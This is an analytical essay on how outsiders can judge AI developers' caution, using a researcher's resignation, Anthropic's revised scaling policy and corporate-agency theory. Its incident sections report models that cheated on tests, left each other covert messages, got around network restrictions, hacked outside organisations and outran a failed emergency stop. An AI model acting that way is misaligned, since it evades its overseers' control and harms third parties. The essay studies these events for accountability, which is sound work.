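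Accounts of how long Coxon spent at Anthropic conflict. He wrote that he had done three years of research "at both OpenAI and Anthropic", which some readers could take to mean three years at each. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, cites a Daily Caller report that he joined Anthropic in July 2026, and mentions critics who put his stay at six weeks. Coxon said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been there for four months. His account is the best because it is first-hand and Anthropic could refute it from its records. It also fits other reporting. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* says he started at OpenAI in 2023 and switched in 2026, and the Wall Street Journal reporter who interviewed him said on a programme carried by TPT, a public television station, that he had moved "a few months ago". So he probably joined Anthropic around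 May and spent the great majority of his three years at OpenAI.

Anthropic's employees have to stay for six months before their shares vest, so Coxon left two months too early to keep any. That may have been a large sacrifice, because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026). Leaving also meant that Coxon had no vested shares that could gain value from the warning, which partly answers the common suspicion that warnings about powerful AI are really advertising for it.

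He still owns shares in OpenAI and could in theory profit from damaging its main competitor, but he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly. He also gained a public profile and said he might go into independent commentary or work for an auditing body. These are ordinary benefits of a well-publicised exit and give little reason to doubt that he meant what he wrote.

Some critics pointed to the careful timing of Coxon's announcement. He gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted his thread, and paddo puts the gap between the newspaper's story and the thread at 18 minutes. Three accounts that post about AI policy shared the thread within another 15 minutes. This looks like a press embargo, in which a reporter gets a story early and agrees to hold it until a set time, as companies arrange for product launches. The timing shows that Coxon planned his exit to attract attention, and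 is a reason not to count the first people who shared the thread as independent support. It doesn't show that anyone paid him or that his claims were false.

### The fear of extinction

In the thread, Coxon claimed that AI developers sincerely think AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Several colleagues confirmed most of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the probability above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another of the company's safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that more senior employees are more worried. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

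This is good corroboration because each of them knows his own beliefs better than anyone else does. Their statements are weaker evidence of how many other employees share the fear, since all three do safety research at the same company. Hubinger's odds also cover a longer period, the next ten years, whereas Coxon wrote of "the end of the decade", about four years away.

Amodei's confirmation was more guarded. Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?* reports that he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", but said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high" and objected to single figures such as 10%. He thinks the risk is very low if the industry takes the right path and could be higher than 10% if it takes the wrong one. He shares the concern but does not endorse Hubinger's estimate.

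Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press but "express fear privately", as quoted in Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. Outsiders could hardly have tested this claim alone. Marks's remark about senior employees supports the part about private fear, and Amodei has partly confirmed the part about public statements. The headline of his CBS News interview, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), quotes him as saying "For too long the industry lied" about the risks.

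The fear is therefore the best-supported of Coxon's claims, but it does little to show whether Anthropic is careful. Researchers might be afraid because they can see carelessness at their company, or because a careful company hired people who already worried about AI. The worry is also common outside these companies. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of AI causing extinction or something similarly bad at 5%.

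### The charge of irresponsibility

Coxon's statement that "neither company is acting responsibly" is a judgement, so nobody can confirm it the way Hubinger confirmed the fear. Its value as evidence depends on the standard he applied. Coxon found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek account of his Wall Street Journal interview. But he no longer believes that any company can responsibly build AI that surpasses people at a wide range of tasks without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Every company trying to build such AI currently fails that standard, however careful it is. The charge may well be true, but it does little to distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

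An invented example shows how little his sincerity changes this. Suppose that a sincere researcher with such a standard would call their employer irresponsible with probability 0.8 if the company was careless and 0.6 if it was careful. An insincere one would do so half the time in either case. For a reader who is 70% sure that the researcher is sincere, the likelihood ratio is:

(0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.71 / 0.57 ≈ 1.25

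That raises the probability of carelessness from 50% to 55%. If the researcher then gives up valuable shares and the reader becomes 95% sure of their sincerity, the ratio rises to about 1.32 and the probability to 57%. The second increase is small because most of the doubt was about the standard, which the sacrifice doesn't address.

Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what would come later, because he thought a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". The admission weakens his own case, so he had little reason to make it up. But it is only mild evidence in Anthropic's favour, because he was there for four months in a job some distance from most safety decisions. His argument that competition leads to shortcuts is plausible, but outsiders can assess it without relying on what he saw.

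Hubinger's reply contains better evidence about Anthropic than Coxon's charge does. He wrote that the company was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on the way to finding one. He was writing about his own area of work while still employed at Anthropic, and the admission was awkward for a company about to sell shares. It is strong evidence about Anthropic's ability, but weaker evidence of how it differs from its competitors, because a careful company could lack a plan too. Marks described the problem as general, writing that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

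### The claim about OpenAI's staff

Coxon was harsher about his former colleagues at OpenAI. He wrote that many of them had not deeply internalised what was at stake for civilisation. The word "many" appears in the full translation of the thread in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's article *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. Nolan leaves it out and attributes the failing to OpenAI's "staff", which turns a loose claim about many employees into one about the whole workforce.

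Even with "many", this is a generalisation about a company with thousands of employees. Coxon had spent well over two years there, so he had much better access than at Anthropic, but he would have known the people he worked with far better than the rest. And nobody can look up how deeply someone has internalised a danger. A colleague who never mentions extinction at work may be indifferent, or may have decided that talking about it doesn't help.

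OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had clearly thought about the stakes. Two days before Coxon's thread, and so not in response to it, he published a blog post that called the race towards self-improving models risky. He favoured voluntary steps to slow down and rules that might bind every company. One chief scientist's views don't refute a claim about many employees, but they make it harder to treat that claim as a description of the company.

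Coxon's comparison of the two companies is more useful than his claim about either one. He worked at both within the same year and thought that people at Anthropic understood the stakes better. He presumably applied the same standards to each, so the difference is less likely to come from him. But it may come from recruitment. Coxon says he moved to Anthropic for its reputation for safety, and if others do the same, its staff will include more people who already worry about AI, even if its managers take no more precautions than the other company's.

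### How Anthropic answered Coxon

Neither company immediately replied to the Associated Press, whose report MPR News published as *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* quotes a 10 September statement from an Anthropic spokesperson, who said the company had "always been transparent that AI will bring both enormous benefits and unprecedented risks" and built models with some of the industry's strongest safeguards. The spokesperson also credited Anthropic with pioneering research into the inner workings of AI models. In the statement, the spokesperson did not deny any of Coxon's claims or address his main complaint, that competition was making the company move too fast.

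Amodei did address the complaint on CNN, but he changed its target. He said Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible company and "wasn't calling out to us", only criticising the industry as a whole. This is partly fair, because Coxon did write that people at Anthropic understand the stakes well. But Coxon also named Anthropic as one of two companies that were not acting responsibly. Readers have reason to believe Amodei's agreement about the danger, because it was an admission, but his account of whom Coxon was criticising deserves less trust because it was convenient for Anthropic.

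The two men also want different things. Coxon thinks that preventing a global race may require sacrifices such as a temporary ban on improving what models can do. As paddo points out, Amodei wrote in his September essay that slowing down did not mean halting training. So when a chief executive agrees with a departing critic, it is worth checking whether they also agree on what the company should do.

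### The stages of an incident

Incidents have one clear advantage over testimony because they do not depend on anyone's motives or memory. Their weakness is that several things go wrong at once and a headline combines them. It helps to separate what the model did, how people had set up the test or training, how the company detected the problem, how it responded, and when it told others.

The model's act is the most dramatic part of an incident but usually the least informative about the company. By the autumn of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all hacked outside organisations. Google then confirmed a report that its Gemini models had done the same to three companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*. If most leading developers have had such a break-in, having had one hardly distinguishes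 a developer from the rest.

An incident's set-up is more informative because people chose it. Anthropic described its three break-ins as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told the models they had no internet access when a misconfiguration had given them some. That explanation shifts blame from the models to the company. Training is also part of the set-up. Mint's *'World has to work together...'* quotes Amodei telling CNN that developers look back and find, "oops, we included some environments that encourage the models to cheat". Such mistakes are better evidence of a company's competence than of its priorities.

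How a company detects, responds to and discloses an incident reveals the most about it. If an alarm goes off and an emergency stop works, someone had paid for monitoring and tested the stop beforehand. Once staff know something is wrong, they must decide whether to halt valuable work and whether to tell the people affected. Both steps can hurt the company, so these decisions reveal what it puts first. Outsiders can often measure the delays too, which lets them compare incidents.

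### Three incidents at OpenAI

It is unclear even why OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Tom's Hardware says they were looking for answers to the hacking test, while METR, which investigated in August, concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. Readers can judge OpenAI without settling this, because the other stages provide better evidence.

OpenAI's technical report found that the company had inadvertently trained the models to cheat and to communicate with one another. The models had been leaving each other messages since May, so for about two months OpenAI either missed the messages or failed to stop them. The attack itself took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face, the victim, announced it on the 16th. OpenAI's monitoring clearly failed here too, because the company did not find that its own agents were the likely attackers until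 the 20th, four days after the announcement, by the dates in its report and in Fortune's coverage.

OpenAI's response and disclosure were better. It paused some evaluations while it added monitoring and safeguards, and later paused some training. The pauses were short, and on 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. But it also published a report in which it blamed its own training, an admission that a company concerned only with its reputation might have left out.

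The incident of 20 September tested the improved monitoring. During a training run, an internal research model got around the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot outside the company. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

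OpenAI detected this incident in minutes, compared with days for the July incident. The two cases differ too much for an exact comparison, but the alert is evidence that monitoring could work. The failed stop is fairly direct evidence against the company, because a developer is entirely responsible for its emergency stop and can test it in advance. The two-and-a-half-hour delay is harder to explain. Staff may have assumed that the automatic stop had worked, or they may have lacked a quick way to stop the run themselves. Either would be a failure of preparation rather than of the model.

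OpenAI responded by suspending training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. This was a significant sacrifice after an incident that had apparently done little damage, and it counts in the company's favour. A company indifferent to the risk would probably have repaired the stop and carried on.

OpenAI handled disclosure worst in Australia, where its agents breached a portal for statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach in September 2026. If OpenAI knew about the breach from the beginning, the delay reflects a decision to keep quiet or a failure to treat the matter as urgent. If it found out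 late, the delay mostly reflects poor detection. Both would be failures by the company, but only the first would be much evidence of how willing it is to be open.

European data protection law generally gives an organisation 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the regulator after becoming aware of it. A similar rule might not have covered the Medicare portal, which held statistics, but the 84-day delay was 28 times as long. A long delay can be stronger evidence than the breach, because careful companies sometimes have agents that access systems they shouldn't, but far fewer of them would wait that long to tell a government agency after finding out.

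Experts disagree about how often such incidents will happen. Tom's Hardware relays interviews in which some expected later disclosures to be less severe as controls improved, while others doubted that a developer could foresee every way a model might go wrong. If the doubters are right, even the most careful companies will keep having incidents, and a model's act will be even weaker evidence of how careful its developer is.

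### When a company blames one employee

Companies sometimes blame one employee for a failure of their own controls, much as outsiders judge a company by one employee. In February 2025, users found that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin wrote on X that an employee had made the change without asking, and that this person had come from OpenAI and had not yet fully absorbed xAI's culture. The company removed the instruction.

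In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to the prompt. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock.

Both explanations may be accurate about who did what, but they don't explain why one person could change the instructions of a widely used product, or why the company learned of the effects after its users did. Babuschkin's explanation resembles the fundamental attribution error. He attributed the failure to a newcomer's attitude and left out the circumstances xAI had created that let the newcomer act alone.

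The repetition is more damaging than either case alone. A careful company might fail to foresee that an employee would change a prompt without permission. But after February xAI knew this could happen, and if it had fixed the problem, another unauthorised change three months later would have been much less likely. Outsiders could therefore infer that xAI probably had not fixed it, even if they knew nothing about the employees involved.

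xAI's explanation in May was better than the one in February because it admitted that the review process had failed and committed the company to specific repairs. That gave outsiders something to check. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks, and this time xAI blamed a code update that had brought old instructions back into use. The cause was different, so the new review of prompts may have worked as intended, but the update had still affected Grok's public answers for about 16 hours.

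## The case for judging the organisation instead of its people

After each Grok incident, an outsider could ask whether xAI had a working procedure for changing the chatbot, and answer without knowing what any employee thought. Some philosophers and lawyers judge companies in general this way. They think outsiders should look at who can decide what, under which rules, and at what the company then does. In their view, employees' beliefs are the wrong kind of evidence about a company, since neither conscientious staff nor an alarmed employee shows whether the company itself is careful.

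### How careful people can staff a careless company

Suppose a developer is about to test a model's hacking skills. One engineer knows that the test environment can reach the internet. Another knows that the model has begun looking for ways out of such environments. A third knows that the automatic stop failed its last trial. All three care about safety and would object if they knew all the facts, but nobody's job is to put the facts together, so the test goes ahead. An outsider who interviewed the engineers would find nothing wrong with their attitudes, because the fault lies in how the company divided the work.

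Sharing the facts would not always be enough. An engineer who refuses to work on a rushed release may lose their job and delay the company by only a few days. Fifty engineers with the same doubts could stop the release together, but none of them knows whether the others would join in. Some may also stay because they think a less careful competitor would take their company's place. If employees at every developer think this, at most one group can be right that its company is the most careful.

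One employee's alarm also doesn't show that a company is careless. A careful company may hire people who expect the worst and pay them to look for problems. These reviewers will object to many releases and will sometimes be overruled. They may be alarmed even if the company fixes what it can and has reasons for rejecting their other objections. They may also be alarmed because the company ignores them every time, and a reader would need the record of its decisions to tell which is happening.

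Employees are still useful as witnesses. In the example, only the engineers could tell an outsider about the internet connection, the model's usual behaviour and the broken stop. The argument is against treating employees' concern, or lack of it, as the company's own.

### How a group can decide what most members reject

In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), the philosopher Peter French argued that a company can have intentions of its own because it has an internal decision structure, made up of a chart of who is responsible for what and rules for when a decision counts as the company's. He imagined three executives at the oil company Gulf deciding whether to join a uranium cartel. They work from reports by junior staff, and so many people have contributed that each contributor's personal motives hardly matter. When the three vote as the rules require, their vote is Gulf's decision.

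Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can hold a position that its members don't, even when everyone votes honestly. Their main example is the discursive dilemma, in which majority votes on the premises yield a conclusion that most members reject.

Imagine a release committee with three members, A, B and C. Its rule is to release a model if and only if the model passed its tests and the safeguards are sufficient.

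| | Model passed its tests | Safeguards suffice | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The committee releases the model if it votes on each premise and applies its rule, but refuses by two to one if it votes directly on release. The members' beliefs are the same in both cases, so an outsider who knew all of them would still need to know the voting procedure to work out what the committee decided.

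Now suppose the committee votes on the premises and someone leaks the members' views. A newspaper reports that two of the three people responsible for approving the model opposed its release. The company replies that the committee found the model had passed its tests and the safeguards were sufficient. Both statements are accurate, so readers would be wrong to conclude that the company overruled its committee or that the leak was false. In the group attribution experiments, people wrongly inferred members' opinions from a group's decision. This committee's decision would mislead them too, even if it came from an honest majority vote.

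List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem is not peculiar to one committee. For connected statements like these, no method of combining opinions can do all of the following:

- accept any consistent opinions that the members might hold;
- give every member equal weight;
- settle each statement only by the members' opinions on that statement, in the same way for every statement;
- always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgements.

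A group that wants to be consistent therefore has to give something up. It can work out the conclusion from the premises, whatever members think of the result, or let one person decide.

The gap can be large in a big company. If 60% of staff think a model passed its tests, 60% think the safeguards are adequate, and the two opinions are independent, only 36% believe both. The other 64% oppose release, even though a majority accepts each premise.

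A company's choice of voting procedure is evidence about its caution. Suppose a model passed its tests but its safeguards are not sufficient, and each committee member judges each of these two questions correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others. If the committee votes on the two questions separately, it wrongly releases the model about 17% of the time, compared with about 11% if it votes directly on release. But if the model is ready, the committee releases it about 61% of the time with separate votes and about 49% with a direct vote. A company that thinks a bad release is much worse than a delay has a reason to prefer the direct vote.

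Members can also vote tactically. B could stop the release by voting that the model failed its tests, even though B believes it passed, so even the votes on the premises may not reveal what members think.

Real developers may not decide by vote. Under the Risk Report procedure in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's experts write an assessment of its models' dangers, and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about training or release. The board normally learns of the decision afterwards. Most of the experts could therefore disagree with a decision that followed every rule.

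### Whose mind the law counts as the company's

The hearsay rules determine whose words a litigant may use against a company. Criminal courts face a harder question, because many crimes require knowledge or intent and a company has no mind of its own. Legal systems resolve this differently, and would reach different verdicts on the developer with the three engineers.

English judges traditionally looked for a company's "directing mind and will", someone senior enough for the law to treat their thoughts as the company's. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1972), a shop had charged a customer full price for washing powder that it advertised at a discount. The House of Lords held that the branch manager, who had failed to catch the mistake, was not Tesco's directing mind, and Tesco won its appeal. A prosecutor using this test against an AI developer would need evidence of what particular people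 at the top knew, such as board minutes and messages to the chief executive, because what its engineers knew would not count.

The directing-mind test favours large companies because their leaders are furthest from the work. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found "the disease of sloppiness" at every level of the ferry's operator. But the manslaughter case against the company collapsed because prosecutors could not prove the crime against anyone senior enough to count as its directing mind.

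In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a US federal appeals court accepted that a company can know what no single employee knows. On 31 occasions a customer had withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not filed the required reports. The trial judge told jurors that the bank's knowledge was the sum of its employees' knowledge, and the appeals court upheld the conviction. Applying this approach requires evidence of what each employee knew and whether the company had a way to bring that knowledge together. By that standard, the developer knew that its test was dangerous. But the bank's offence also had to be wilful, which the court allowed jurors to infer from flagrant indifference to the reporting rules. Some later US courts have refused to add up innocent employees' knowledge to establish a guilty intention.

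Australia's federal Criminal Code puts more weight on how a company works. A court can attribute intention, knowledge or recklessness to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, or which failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. The code defines corporate culture as an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice, in the company generally or in the part of it where the offence took place. Relevant evidence includes training, the treatment of earlier violations, and whether employees reasonably expected a senior manager to approve the offence. Some employee beliefs would therefore be good evidence, such as an engineer's well-founded expectation that the boss wouldn't mind a skipped check, though an engineer's fear of AI would be irrelevant.

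The United Kingdom widened its own test in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. A company is now guilty of certain economic crimes, such as fraud, if a senior manager commits them while acting within their actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant part in managing a substantial part of the business, so their real role matters more than their title. In 2025 the government introduced a bill to extend the rule to all crimes. Under that bill, a head of testing who committed an offence could make the developer guilty even if the board knew nothing. Knowledge scattered among three engineers would still not be enough to make the developer guilty.

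Outsiders can judge a developer by more than one standard, because "safety stance" has several meanings. What the leaders knew is the best guide to their intentions. Whether the company could combine what its engineers knew is better evidence of its ability to run dangerous tests, and how it treats skipped checks is evidence of its conduct.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's safety framework is a good test of this approach because the company changed it openly and in writing. The original 2023 version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which drops that unconditional pledge.

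The rewrite was the organisation's decision in French's sense. Under the policy's rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and appoints some of the company's directors. The new version was the company's policy even if an employee hated it.

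Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause was that risk depends on what every developer does. It wrote that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose the ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

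In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that the old policy had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results. Government action had been slow. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit.

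The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company promised regular Risk Reports, with outside review in some cases, and a published list of safety goals that it does not treat as hard commitments. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it kept a duty to delay in two situations. One is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic has not yet matched them.

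Neither duty covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic used to justify the change. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* recalls a similar complaint about an Anthropic promise to slow down if every rival did, which the blogger had called "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

Other critics disagreed about what the rewrite revealed. Heidy Khlaaf, in comments republished by the AI Now Institute, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that no longer served its interests, to show that it was "open for business". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase* and had defended Anthropic over Claude Opus 4, was less cynical about its motives. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he thanked the company for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises,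 but he thought it had broken promises people relied on and had made it harder for others to trust or coordinate with it.

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who supported the change, answered this kind of criticism in advance. He pointed out in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Anthropic had also warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Mowshowitz objects that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments. His absence matters little if the promise was the company's, since a company can't escape a promise by replacing the people who wrote it. The warnings matter more, because they make the original pledge weaker than many people had thought.

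Whether the change was wise depends on whether pausing alone would remove more risk than it added, which outsiders can't easily judge. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if Anthropic continues, and its own models account for 2 percentage points of that. Pausing alone would remove those 2 points but might add others by giving less careful companies more customers and influence. If it added 3, the total would rise to 11%, and if it added 1, the total would fall to 9%. Anthropic's argument requires that pausing would raise the total, but the policy contains no estimate of either effect. Any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals could use the same argument to keep going.

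To guard against abuse of this reasoning, Anthropic requires the board and the trust to explicitly approve the Risk Report when a comparison with other companies' risks plays a major part in a decision to proceed. This constrains the chief executive but does not guarantee caution, since the board also approved the rewrite.

So the rewrite is strong evidence about Anthropic's commitments but much weaker evidence about its leaders' fears. A board that cared only about revenue might have adopted it, but so might a board that was terrified of AI and believed that pausing alone would backfire.

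### What Anthropic did afterwards

Anthropic has kept changing the policy, and not always in the same direction. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. But in July it narrowed internal access to the full reports. It had previously promised them to all staff with regular clearance, but version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires it to share them with at least 200 employees. Anthropic said some information had become too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company, but the change means fewer employees can check the public version against the original.

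On 30 November Anthropic went beyond its duties by pausing the general release of new advanced models, in addition to delaying the training of its next one. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called the training delay proactive and said that no particular safety risk had caused it. Someone who had predicted Anthropic's conduct only from the pledge it dropped in February would have expected less caution.

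Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one. The blogger still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had mentioned it in the prospectus for its share sale in October, where a false statement carries legal risk. But Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough for the pause to end. The pause is evidence of what the company was willing to do that month, but it doesn't commit the company to anything next time.

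### When founders can overrule the structure

Sceptics of this approach point out that a formal decision structure may reveal little about who really decides. If a founder can ignore or rewrite the rules, the founder's intentions are better evidence than the rules.

Anthropic's record partly supports them. In 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It disclosed the lapse, which suggests that people took the rule seriously, but it also extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed work. In October 2026 it completed one of its non-binding goals almost three months early. That goal, described in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, was to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to do so. The tasks were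 very different and Anthropic judged its own performance on both, but in these two cases, whether a commitment was binding did not predict whether the company would meet it on time.

The formal rules also give a few individuals wide discretion. Amodei is one of the two people who normally make the final decision on a Risk Report. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that he thinks AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That statement sets no threshold or procedure that would let an outsider tell when the company had to stop, so its value depends on what Amodei and his colleagues believe and whether they would act on it.

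A defender of the organisational view can accept this. French's chart is supposed to show where authority lies, so if one person can overrule everyone else, an accurate chart would show it. A person's intentions then matter in proportion to their power over the decision. Amodei's beliefs about a pause are important evidence about Anthropic, while those of a researcher with no say in releases, such as Coxon, are not. List and Pettit likewise hold that blaming a group doesn't excuse the people who acted for it.

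But even a powerful founder needs other people to carry out decisions. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its formal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The opinion of nine-tenths of the staff turned out to be a better guide to what OpenAI would do than the board's legal powers, though a single employee's opinion of Altman would have been almost worthless for that purpose.

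## Do the employees who speak represent those who do not?

Outsiders usually hear from one or two employees and have to guess what the rest think. An exception came in November 2023, when nine-tenths of OpenAI's staff backed Altman. A few speakers would be a fair sample if worried and contented employees were equally free and equally keen to talk. Neither condition is likely to hold at AI developers, and the obstacles to speaking have changed considerably since 2024.

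### What it costs to speak

Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024 that OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention the agreement itself, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign and expected to give up shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that the clause allowing it to do so embarrassed him. Within days the company dropped the clause and released most former employees from the promise not to criticise it. Anthropic admitted in July 2024 that some of its own severance agreements had contained similar terms, and said it would not enforce them against anyone with safety concerns.

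Before these changes, a former OpenAI employee's silence was almost no evidence that they were content. It is slightly stronger evidence now, but confidentiality agreements remain, partly because developers have real secrets to protect. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained that broad agreements kept them from voicing concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues", as The Hill reported. Six of them signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Employees who can't publish test results can still say they are worried, so public warnings probably contain more general alarm and fewer checkable details than they would without confidentiality agreements.

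Shares give current employees another reason to wait. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth $98.2 billion on paper at the end of June 2026, and about half of that had vested, meaning employees had fully earned it. The unvested half would average about $9 million for each of the 5,300 people who worked there in September, though the real distribution is surely very uneven. People who have left may still care about the share price, because current and former employees can sell only in stages after the company lists on the stock market. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* gives a schedule that begins with up to 316 million shares on the first trading day and continues for months.

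Recent recruits have the least to lose. Coxon, for example, left before any of his Anthropic shares had vested. Recent recruits also know the least about the company, while employees who could describe several years of decisions usually have the most money at stake.

Staff at large companies generally need permission to give interviews, and communications departments may ask to check a podcast before it goes out. Someone who alarms the audience may not get permission again. Employees in authorised interviews will therefore tend to sound calmer than their colleagues, while those who talk to reporters in secret will tend to be more worried or frustrated.

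### Protected warnings and newsworthy ones

The law now protects some employees who give warnings, mostly in reports the public never sees. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act, so the act does not protect a statement to a newspaper. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally.

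In August 2026, the European Union began protecting people who report breaches of the AI Act. The protection generally covers public statements only if the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. Anthropic's listing also brought its staff under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an older US law that protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a supervisor or regulator.

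If these channels work well, fewer alarmed employees will need to go public. A fall in public complaints could mean staff are less worried, or that they are complaining to the attorney general instead. From 2027 the attorney general must publish a yearly anonymised summary of the reports from California's covered employees, which should help outsiders tell the difference.

Journalists then choose among the people willing to talk, and a dramatic exit makes a better story. In *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, Landymore called Mrinank Sharma's resignation letter "painfully devoid of specifics" but still devoted an article to it. Near the end, he gave two sentences to Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher at OpenAI who accused the company in an internal message of turning his research team into a propaganda arm, then left quietly. Cunningham's complaint was more specific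 than Sharma's and concerned his own work. Anyone who learns about resignations from headlines will probably overestimate how many people leave with warnings about the fate of the world and underestimate how many leave over a dispute with their managers.

Attention is also very uneven. Coxon's thread drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, left around the same time, partly because he was no longer confident that the company's existence made the world better. He published his reasons about three months later in an essay addressed to his former colleagues.

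### Exit, voice and hidden opinions

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of a declining organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. The people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses the members who would have complained loudest.

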